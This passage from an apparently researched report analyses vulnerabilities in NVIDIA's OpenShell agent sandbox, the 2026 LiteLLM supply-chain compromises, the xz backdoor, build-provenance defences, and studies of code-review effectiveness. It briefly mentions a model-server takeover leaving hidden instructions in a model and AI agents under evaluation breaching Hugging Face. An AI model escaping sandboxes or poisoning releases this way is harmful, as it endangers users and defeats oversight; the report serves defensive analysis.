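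| CVE-2026-65092 | OpenShell request rules, Linux | Policy bypass | High | – | Security NEXT |
| CVE-2026-24222 | NemoClaw sandbox setup | Exposure of host settings | 8.6 | Before 0.0.18 | CERT.hr, RedGem |
| CVE-2026-65105 | NemoClaw with a local model server | Access to the agent's model | 8.1 | 0 to 0.0.25 | eSecurity Planet |
| CVE-2026-65081 | NemoClaw installation | Execution of untrusted code | 8.1 | – | CERT.hr, stack.watch |

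OpenShell had reached version 0.1.2 by the end of September. On 28 September, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that combines two NVIDIA products, OpenShell and Sentry, with security enforcement built into the company's BlueField-4 chips.

### Who found the vulnerabilities, and how old they were

The security firm NSFOCUS reports that an outside company, Oasis Security, disclosed the flaw involving the local model server. It describes a complete takeover of the model service, with hidden instructions that persist in the model. eSecurity Planet reports that NVIDIA listed only information disclosure and denial of service as possible effects. A company that read only NVIDIA's description might conclude that its agents' behaviour was not at risk.

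Neither Lutra Security's entry on the OpenShell sandbox escape nor OSV's entry on the command injection lists a finder, so the entries don't show whether NVIDIA's staff, outside reviewers or AI tools found the vulnerabilities.

The version numbers give a better idea of how long the flaws lasted. Both entries list versions up to 0.0.33 as affected. NVIDIA's *OpenShell v0.0.41* (2026) announced a later version on 14 May, 59 days after the March preview. If the affected ranges are correct and the code became public with that preview, new releases contained these two flaws for at most about two months. OSV lists 32 affected releases, starting with the first, but that doesn't prove the flaw was there from the beginning, because a supplier may mark every old version as affected without checking each one.

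NVIDIA published the two CVEs 103 days after announcing version 0.0.41. Anyone who had kept up with new releases was safe from these flaws well before the bulletin. For example, NemoClaw was using OpenShell 0.0.85 by mid-July. But until the bulletin, users who stayed on 0.0.33 had no public CVE from which to learn that updating was urgent. Meanwhile, an attacker could have compared the old and new code in the open repository and noticed the change.

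It is unclear whether NVIDIA fixed the flaws knowingly in the spring or removed them by accident while changing the code. It reserved the number for the sandbox escape on 21 July, but this doesn't show when the flaw was discovered. NVIDIA had reserved the number for April's NemoClaw vulnerability on 21 January, almost two months before NemoClaw's preview, which suggests that it sets numbers aside in advance.

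The evidence on attacks is limited. In early May, Cybersecurity Help's *Exposure of Sensitive System Information to an Unauthorized Control Sphere* (2026) listed no public exploit for April's vulnerability. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65096* (2026) covers a flaw in NemoClaw's connection to the messaging service Telegram. It notes that the flaw wasn't in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, but OpenCVE generated that note on the evening NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, so it can't reflect later attacks. Neither entry covers the two critical vulnerabilities in OpenShell.

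### Adoption of early software

NVIDIA described OpenShell as an early preview. The README in one copy of the repository, NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, called it "alpha software" for one developer, one environment and one gateway. NVIDIA's guide for people trying it out advises using a clean computer or an isolated virtual machine and never connecting production accounts.

Large suppliers were already building on OpenShell. On 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the Linux distributors Canonical and Red Hat were integrating it. NVIDIA also said it was working with Microsoft on a version for personal agents on Windows. GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit* reports that SAP was embedding OpenShell in the software that runs its business agents, and that ServiceNow had used it to secure an agent for office computers.

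Reports put the number of organisations involved at "more than 100", but some call them partners and others users. A partner might contribute to the design, test compatibility or plan an integration without running any agents in OpenShell. A partner such as SAP could also bring OpenShell to many customers, who might not know that they depend on it. Estimating how many organisations one vulnerability could expose would require NVIDIA or its partners to publish the number of active deployments and the versions they run.

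NVIDIA also claims that OpenShell could have stopped agents that OpenAI was evaluating from breaching Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenShell's design makes this plausible, because it blocks connections to destinations that the policy doesn't list. An up-to-date installation in July would also not have had the two flaws whose affected versions are known. But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and such agents might find unreported flaws.

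No public test of the claim is known. A convincing test would run the same agents in OpenShell, repeat the evaluation many times with both the default and the strictest settings, and count how often the agents escaped. It would also need to check that the agents could still do the evaluation's tasks, since a sandbox that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

### Two readings of the CVE count

The 18 CVEs may be a sign that review is working. People found serious flaws, NVIDIA disclosed them, and at least two of the worst appeared in new releases for only about two months. A product with no published CVEs might have had no reviewers, or its supplier might have fixed flaws without disclosing them.

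Oasis Security found the flaw from outside the project, which supports this interpretation but is weak evidence that open source in particular helps. A researcher can test a running installation and discover that a web page reaches a local model server. We would need to know that Oasis Security found the flaw by reading the public code before crediting open source.

The other interpretation is that companies adopted young code too early. NVIDIA's own warnings support this, as do the types of mistake. Command injection, unsafe search paths and failures to restrict input are familiar problems in ordinary software too. They show that a product can have a careful design, including a mathematical check of its policies, and still contain basic errors in the surrounding code.

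Both interpretations can be true. The documents provide good evidence that suppliers started building on unfinished software, but whether review is catching most of its flaws remains open. The number of CVEs can't settle this, because it depends on both how many vulnerabilities the code contains and what share of them people find. Eighteen CVEs could be 90% of 20 vulnerabilities, leaving 2 undiscovered, or 10% of 180, leaving 162.

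Dates and credits for each finding would help distinguish these possibilities. If reviewers spend the same effort each month and find fewer serious flaws in code from March or earlier, that code is probably improving. A steady supply of new findings in that older code would suggest that many flaws remain. Findings in new features would suggest that developers are adding code faster than reviewers can check it. OpenShell went from version 0.0.41 to at least 0.0.85 in about two months, so reviewers have had a lot of new code to check.

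Two independent audits of the same version could even provide a rough estimate of the number left. If one team finds n₁ vulnerabilities, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is:

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first team finds 12 vulnerabilities and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team has found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%, so its 12 are probably about 60% of the total, which would make the total about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about 4. If they have only 2 in common, the estimated total is 60, and about 40 remain.

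This estimate assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The remaining vulnerabilities would be hard for both teams to find, and an attacker needs only one.

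## When the released package differs from the reviewed code

Even a perfect audit of OpenShell's repository would protect users only if the package they install matches the audited code. This is the fourth step in the argument for open source. Twice in 2026, attackers made the package differ from the public code at LiteLLM, the open-source gateway mentioned earlier. Both times the public code was clean, but the package stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it.

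### From repository to user

A Python program usually reaches its users in four stages:

1. Developers keep the source code, with a history of every change, in a repository on a site such as GitHub.
2. A build system copies the code, tests it and assembles a package. Most projects automate this in a CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery).
3. The pipeline uploads the package to a registry. The main one for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which accepts a new version from anyone who presents a valid credential for the project.
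4. The user runs an installer, which downloads the newest version unless the user has "pinned" the package by naming an exact one.

Let s be the source code that reviewers read, B the build process, and p the package that users install. Reading s tells users something about p only if:

p = B(s)

and B adds nothing harmful of its own. An attacker can replace p at the registry, alter B, or give B something other than s to work on. None of these changes s, so a reviewer of the repository has nothing to find. PyPI doesn't rebuild packages from source, so a mismatch doesn't stop an upload.

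### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) traces it to 27 February, when an intruder used a badly configured workflow in Trivy's repository to steal credentials. On 1 March, Aqua revoked the credentials it knew about, but not all at once. At least one account kept working while Aqua issued replacements, and the intruder may have used it to read the new credentials.

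On 19 March the attackers, a group that researchers call TeamPCP, published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). A tag is a label that points to one state of the code. Projects that referred to Trivy by tag therefore ran the malicious code without changing anything themselves. The added code searched the build system for secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to succeed.

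The security company Checkmarx makes KICS, a scanner for the files that configure cloud systems. Checkmarx said the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to access its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files from there. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign reached Checkmarx and npm, the main JavaScript registry, before it reached PyPI on 24 March.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their own code. CloudSEK (2026) reports that LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version, so it picked up the malicious version. The scan's environment also contained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM to PyPI and to two registries for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. According to Integrity360 (2026), the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Three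 days later they did the same to Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

Trivy was a shared cause of failure, as defined earlier. Many unrelated projects had added the same scanner to make their releases safer, and each ran it where it could reach valuable credentials. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who thinks the attackers chose security tools for this reason.

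The published accounts differ on how the two LiteLLM versions got onto PyPI. CloudSEK's report says LiteLLM's compromised pipeline built and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly. An advisory from the Python Packaging Authority, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, also describes a stolen token followed by an upload. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that the accounts describe different stages of one attack, in which Trivy exposed the token and the attackers then used it.

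Direct upload is the better-supported explanation, but nobody has published the log of the scan that exposed the token, or a PyPI record that ties the upload to that token. Which explanation is correct affects which defences would have worked, because a direct upload replaces p, while a compromised pipeline changes B.

### Why a gateway exposes so many credentials

LiteLLM lets an application call more than 100 language models through one interface. It also offers gateways for agents and for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (LiteLLM, 2026). Like other gateways, it uses the keys for the services behind it, and it can store those keys in its own database.

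Besides those keys, the malware also collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and access tokens for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secrets that the malware searched for. On a build server, such credentials can let an attacker change source code or publish more packages, which is how the campaign had moved from Trivy to LiteLLM.

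Many of the affected computers were not running a gateway. LiteLLM is also a library that other AI tools install automatically, so a developer could have it without choosing to install it. Version 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its dependencies. The attack probably therefore harmed developers' computers and build servers more than production gateways, although some companies had built their own images with unpinned packages.

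### Who noticed, and how

LiteLLM's team says that the malicious code was never in the project's public repository and that nobody pushed any to the main branch. Endor Labs compared the packages with the GitHub code and found the malicious code only in the packages. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) adds that GitHub had no release matching the two malicious versions.

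Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch found the attack because his computer crashed. A plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed version 1.82.8 as one of its dependencies. The malicious startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of resources. Trend Micro (2026) describes this as a bug in the malware.

McMahon then investigated with help from Anthropic's Claude. Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026) links to the transcripts, in which Claude downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container, found the malicious file and suggested whom to contact at PyPI. This was quick because Python packages are easy to unpack and mostly contain readable code. But McMahon inspected the package only because it had crashed his machine. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply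 Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) first reported version 1.82.8 and added 1.82.7, which lacked the startup file, in a later update.

The attackers also used a maintainer's account to close the GitHub issue about the malware as "not planned". Meanwhile, bots filled the issue with thank-you messages, which StepSecurity interprets as an attempt to make casual readers think the problem was solved. This could have misled users who relied on the project's own page for warnings.

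### What the conflicting figures measure

LiteLLM's team says the two versions were online for about 40 minutes, while other accounts say about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. This figure is the most credible because PyPI ran the registry and imposed the quarantine.

The other known times also rule out 40 minutes. Forty minutes from 10:39, the packages would have disappeared at about 11:19, but FutureSearch didn't discover the malware until 11:48, and McMahon could still download it from PyPI after that. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58 if measured from the upload of version 1.82.7, and the quarantine followed at about 13:11. The three-hour figure in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38, which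 is much closer to 13:11.

The download figures cover different periods. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before the quarantine. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* (Shi's AI Notebook, 2026) gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The rates are similar, at roughly 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so 46,996 may be an accurate count for part of PyPI's period. PyPI's figure is the better estimate of the total.

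LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. From that rate, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations were taking the latest version automatically. The number of victims could be higher or lower than the number of downloads, because one build server may download a package hundreds of times a day, while a company's internal mirror may download it once and pass it to hundreds of computers.

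Estimates of the number of organisations come from files that the attackers had collected. CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 of these files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The headline of The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives a lower figure, but the article gives more than 2,500. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), the security firm Hudson Rock analysed 433,909 files and linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. The nearly identical file counts suggest that both firms had the same collection, so their estimates probably aren't independent.

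CloudSEK describes these organisations as "potentially exposed". Appearing in the data doesn't prove that an organisation lost a credential. CloudSEK's table lists Volkswagen, for example, with 2,242 pipeline runs but no secrets. The true number may also be higher, because Hudson Rock could link only about 27% of the files to a domain.

These figures also cover more than LiteLLM, since CloudSEK's data come from the compromised versions of Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM together. NopalCyber (2026) reports that most of the organisations had been exposed through Trivy before the LiteLLM packages appeared. There are also more than three times as many files as LiteLLM downloads, which suggests that LiteLLM was not the only source, although one installation could have produced several files. Hudson Rock's headline overstates LiteLLM's share by attributing the whole breach to it.

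Far fewer victims have been confirmed. The recruitment company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Other victims may emerge, because removing a package doesn't cancel the credentials it stole. TechRadar reported that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the attack.

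### The October attack on LiteLLM's own pipeline

After March, LiteLLM's team paused releases for a week and rebuilt the pipeline. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes isolated build environments and temporary credentials. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the team signed its container images and that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release. But on 21 October 2026, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

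The team later traced the attack to a key that somebody had accidentally committed to a public repository in May. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used it to enter an experimental LiteLLM service and steal a token belonging to an owner of the project's GitHub organisation. With the owner's access, the attacker stole tokens from two more engineers.

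LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could release a version together. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The rule required two accounts, but the attacker had reached both through one stolen owner token. The two approvals were therefore not independent, like security layers that share a cause of failure.

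The official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, but the altered pipeline fetched its code from a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". In the earlier formula, B had received something other than s.

Detection was much faster than in March. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the release within six minutes. They could do this because anyone can scan a new PyPI package, whether or not its source code is open. But PyPI took about an hour and 40 minutes to quarantine the release, during which users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) says the attacker began testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them.

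### xz Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

In March 2024, two years before the LiteLLM attacks, a developer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of open-source compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years sending useful changes, and the project's overworked maintainer had gradually given Jia Tan authority to publish releases, so nobody had to steal a publishing credential.

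Jia Tan put the backdoor's harmful code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but put the script that activated it only in the release archives, the bundles of source code from which Linux distributions build their packages. Someone reading the repository could therefore see the test files but not the instructions that turned them into part of the program. Some difference between the two was normal, because developers routinely added automatically generated build scripts to the archives.

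Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz contained the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loads the xz library indirectly, and the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on those systems. It had reached development and testing versions of several Linux distributions but few stable ones.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while measuring database performance. He noticed that failed login attempts were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors that a memory-checking tool had reported a few weeks earlier. He followed both clues to the xz library and published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a public security mailing list.

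Open source helped Freund investigate once he suspected a problem. He could inspect the library's source code, compare the release archive with the repository and see who had added the test files. Other people could then check his findings and review Jia Tan's past contributions. If a supplier had provided only a compiled program, Freund could still have measured the delay, but he would have found it harder to trace the cause.

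Nobody reading the code had raised the alarm in the 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out. The most suspicious part wasn't in the repository, and a reviewer can't learn much from a compressed test file. Open development had also given the attacker a way in, since a stranger could earn trust by contributing. A company can hire a malicious employee too, but it usually knows more about an employee than xz's maintainer knew about Jia Tan.

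McMahon's crash and Freund's half-second delay both came from flaws in the attackers' work. A more careful attacker might leave no such clue, so these cases can't show how many poisoned releases people catch. The October attack is more encouraging because automated scanners caught it without a computer having to fail first. But that package contained recognisable malware, and a subtle change to a gateway's access rules could be much harder to spot.

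### What reproducible builds, attestations and temporary credentials would have stopped

Developers have three main ways to connect a package more securely to its source code. The table shows whether each would have stopped these attacks.

| Measure | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | xz Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Yes, if someone compared the package with the repository before users installed it | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the rebuild started from the repository, not the release archive |
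| Provenance attestations | Yes, if installers rejected packages without a valid one | Only if someone checked the exact name of the source repository | No, but they could have exposed the hidden script to reviewers |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably, if scanning and publishing ran separately | No | No |

With a reproducible build, an independent builder can run B on s and check that the result is identical to p. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as the time recorded in a file, so developers first have to remove these differences. This comparison would have revealed both LiteLLM attacks. After March, LiteLLM's team similarly compared the contents of releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding code on GitHub and found that they matched.

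The comparison protects users only if it happens before they install the package. A rebuild that finished at midday on 24 March would have been too late for anyone who installed LiteLLM at 11:00. Users could delay updates to allow time for the comparison, but that would also delay security fixes.

For xz, everyone who rebuilt from the release archive would have obtained the same backdoored library, and the matching results could have given false reassurance. A rebuild from the repository would have produced a clean library, and the difference would have been a reason to investigate. Independent builders can also get the same bad result by sharing a compromised tool. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code.

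A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package. An installer can check that the signature is valid, that the record belongs to this exact file, and that the source is the expected repository. In March the attackers used a stolen token to upload their packages outside LiteLLM's pipeline, so they couldn't have produced a valid attestation from that pipeline. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's attestation system only after the attack. Until then, a missing attestation would have looked normal, and an installer that required one would have rejected every version of LiteLLM.

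The October release came from LiteLLM's real pipeline, so a user who checked only the signature would have accepted it. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed the lookalike repository as the source. Anyone who compared that name with the correct one could have found the mismatch. A program could do this reliably, but a person might miss the hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) has since replaced its stored signing key with temporary ones. Temporary keys are harder to steal, but the October attacker didn't need to steal a key, because the pipeline signed the malicious package automatically.

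If Linux distributions had accepted only xz archives with attestations showing that an automated system had built them from the public repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the activating script there too, where reviewers would have had a chance to see it. They might still have missed it, and the attestation would then have correctly recorded that the backdoored package came from the official repository.

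Temporary credentials help guard against the theft of publishing tokens. PyPI's traditional tokens work until somebody revokes them. Its newer system, Trusted Publishers, verifies with the build service which project and workflow is running, then issues a token that soon expires. With this system, LiteLLM's pipeline would have had no permanent PyPI token for the Trivy scan to expose. But LiteLLM would have had to change how it published, because its pipeline ran on CircleCI, which isn't among the four services that PyPI's report lists as supported.

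This would probably have stopped the March attack as the attackers carried it out, but they might have adapted. CloudSEK found that the malicious Trivy code searched the memory of GitHub's build machines, which can hold temporary tokens while a job runs. An attacker can use such a token immediately, so a project also has to run its scanners in a separate job that can't publish anything.

LiteLLM was already using Trusted Publishers in October, but the attacker had gained control of the workflow that PyPI trusted. Jia Tan, the attacker in the xz case, was an authorised publisher, so PyPI-style temporary credentials would still have allowed the release.

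## How well human reviewers find vulnerabilities

Reproducible builds and attestations can at best ensure that users install the code that reviewers read. If the reviewers missed a vulnerability, users install it too. The argument for open source therefore also depends on someone reading the vulnerable code and recognising what is wrong with it.

People mostly read source code during code review, when at least one other developer reads a change before it joins the main code. These reviewers look for many things, including ordinary bugs, confusing structure and missing tests. In a security review, the reader looks specifically for vulnerabilities.

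### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to know which vulnerabilities the code contains. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, and none of the developers found all seven.

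This result rules out near-perfect reviewers, but the reviewers could still be fairly good. A developer with an even chance of finding each vulnerability would find all seven less than 1% of the time, and there is a 79% chance that none of 30 such developers would find them all.

Larissa Braz of the University of Zurich and her colleagues later ran two larger experiments online. In the first, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), they asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. They didn't mention security. For 80 participants, the code contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command, so the input can change what the command does. For the other 66, the code didn't check a number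 the user entered, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one.

The SQL injection was much easier to find. In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) reported it, while 14 of 66 (21%) reported the unchecked number. Both flaws come from trusting user input, and both are simple to fix. But SQL injection is a standard textbook example, while reviewers have to work out for themselves what a negative number of holidays would do.

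The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. The remaining 60 participants never found the flaw in their code.

Some of the 20 late successes may not be due to the warning. Everyone who took a second look had received it, so there is no way to tell how many would have succeeded on a second reading without it. Three people also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident enough to report it, so their noticing it would not have helped a project.

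The later experiment avoided the problem of the second look by giving different groups different instructions from the start. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review 160 lines of code for registering users of a website. The code had two vulnerabilities: it could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups:

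- 33 people received ordinary instructions for a code review.
- 41 people also learned that the researchers were interested in security, and received a definition of a vulnerability.
- 35 people received the security instruction and a checklist of 22 items.
- 41 people received the security instruction and a checklist of seven items, all relevant to this particular code.

Of the 33 people given ordinary instructions, 1 found the logged password and 7 found the use of MD5. Of the 41 people given only the security instruction, 19 found the password and 25 found the use of MD5. Adding a checklist made no measurable difference, even when it was tailored to the code.

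Eight of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the 117 instructed reviewers (72%). The probability of detection rose about threefold, a large effect for a short instruction. The paper's abstract gives an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is the increase in the odds (the number of reviewers who succeeded divided by the number who failed), which rose from 8:25 to 84:33.

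The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Many uninstructed reviewers had focused on other qualities of the code, such as its structure. Three said finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would assess security separately. The only uninstructed reviewer who caught the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

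*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) also found that most of the developers it surveyed didn't mention security at first. When the researchers asked about it, they said they always considered it during reviews.

The exact detection rates may not carry over to real projects. Participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and the incentive was a five-dollar donation to charity. Of the 522 people who opened the link to the 2022 experiment, 357 didn't finish, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. Developers on a real project know its code better and have more at stake, but they also have deadlines and far more than 160 lines to read. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates because participants were randomly assigned their instructions.

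### How detection adds up across reviewers

Raymond's argument relies on many reviewers, so one person's poor performance doesn't refute it. Suppose each reviewer finds a particular vulnerability with probability d, independently of the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1-d, and k reviewers all miss it with probability:

(1-d)ᵏ

The table applies this to the detection rates from the two Zurich experiments. The last column gives the number of reviewers needed for a 95% chance that at least one finds the vulnerability.

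| Vulnerability | Told to look for security problems? | Found by | d | Chance that five reviewers miss it | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 | 65% | 0.5% | 3 |
| Unchecked number | No | 14 of 66 | 21% | 30% | 13 |
| Use of MD5 | No | 7 of 33 | 21% | 30% | 13 |
| Use of MD5 | Yes | 25 of 41 | 61% | 0.9% | 4 |
| Password in error log | No | 1 of 33 | 3% | 86% | 98 |
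| Password in error log | Yes | 19 of 41 | 46% | 4% | 5 |

If reviewers are independent, thirteen who each have a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw will probably find it between them. But for the logged password, five reviewers who know what they are looking for do as well as 98 who don't. The figure of 98 is very rough because it rests on a single success, and the data are compatible with anything from about 20 reviewers to several thousand.

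The formula applies to one vulnerability at a time, and using an average detection rate makes review look more effective than it is. Suppose half of a gateway's vulnerabilities are as easy to find as the SQL injection and half are as hard as the unchecked number. The average detection rate is 43%, for which the formula gives a miss rate of 6% with five reviewers. Together, the five would actually miss 0.5% of the easy vulnerabilities and 30% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall. With ten reviewers, the formula gives 0.4%, but they would miss 4.6%, nearly all of them hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs.

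Reviewers on the same project also tend to have similar training and make similar assumptions. If there is a probability b that a vulnerability is of a kind nobody in the group would recognise, the chance that it escapes k reviewers becomes:

b + (1-b)(1-d)ᵏ

Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula for AI auditors has the same form. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.46, five reviewers miss the vulnerability about 24% of the time, and adding more reviewers from the same group cannot bring this below 20%. The value of b is only an illustration, but the experiments show that such gaps in knowledge are common. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the use of MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. One participant with a checklist looked at the algorithm and judged it a good choice.

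The formula also assumes that k people actually read the code. If nobody does, k is zero and the chance of missing the vulnerability is 100%. Publishing the code doesn't assign anyone to read it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use an open-source gateway, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having someone read the file that contains the vulnerability. On average one person reads it, but there is a 37% chance that nobody does. If each reader has a 21% chance of finding the flaw, the 10,000 organisations together have a 19% chance, slightly less than a single reviewer assigned to that file.

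More users might not help either. If each organisation assumes that others have already checked the code, each becomes less likely to read it as the number of users grows. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, made a related point about why damaging vulnerabilities kept turning up in open-source software. He said that in these cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

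Many packages don't get regular code review, even from their own developers. The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard tool checks GitHub projects for practices such as code review. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) used it to compare packages on npm and PyPI, and found gaps in code review and other practices in both registries.

### What reviewers of Chromium OS caught and missed

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied which vulnerabilities get past reviewers in a large project, which experiments with planted flaws can't show. They collected 404,878 reviews, dated March 2011 to March 2019, from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires every change to be reviewed.

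The study found successful reviews by searching reviewers' comments for 105 security-related words and reading the promising ones. This produced 516 reviews in which someone had caught a vulnerability. To find unsuccessful reviews, the study took 239 vulnerabilities that the project later fixed and traced each one to the changes that introduced it. Reviewers had approved 374 such changes.

The study's data can be used to compare the types of vulnerability in each group, but they don't show that reviewers caught 58% of vulnerabilities. The researchers gathered the two groups by different methods, so the ratio between them depends on how they searched. The data also leave out vulnerabilities that reviewers missed and nobody has found since.

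| Type of vulnerability | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

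Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers usually caught vulnerabilities they could recognise from a few lines of code, but tended to miss those that required running the program or understanding a much larger part of it. A reviewer can see a dangerous function wherever it appears, but has to know who can reach the code and which checks have already happened to notice that a permission check is missing.

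The search method may exaggerate the contrast. The 105 search terms included the names of several dangerous functions, so comments about them were easy to find. But the terms also included "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate", so the method alone probably doesn't explain why reviewers caught only eight access control problems.

This pattern is a problem for shared agent security layers because a gateway or policy engine mainly checks input and controls access, and reviewers in the study missed far more vulnerabilities of each kind than they caught. One of OpenShell's two critical vulnerabilities was a failure to check input.

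The study also found that reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability when the review took longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when the change was meant to fix a bug. They were less likely to catch one when the change affected more directories. Reviewers who had done more reviews in total did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried, but had no data to test this.

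The number of reviewers made no detectable difference. Under the simple formula, more reviewers should always help, so this result is some evidence that reviewers on the same project share blind spots or rely on each other. But if the project gives its most difficult changes to more reviewers, their difficulty could hide the benefit of the extra people.

### Why heavily reviewed code can have more vulnerabilities

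Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Raymond's claim, often called Linus's law, against the opposite idea that having too many developers makes code less secure. They used the change history of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to see which developers had worked on each file, then compared this with the file's known vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2010) extended the analysis to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. Across the case studies, files that six or more developers had changed were more likely to have at least one vulnerability after release.

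This is only an indirect test of Raymond's claim, because changing a file is different from reviewing it, and each new developer can introduce mistakes as well as notice them. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) tested the claim more directly, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in the Chromium browser project. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, but files whose reviewers had experience with security problems were less likely to be.

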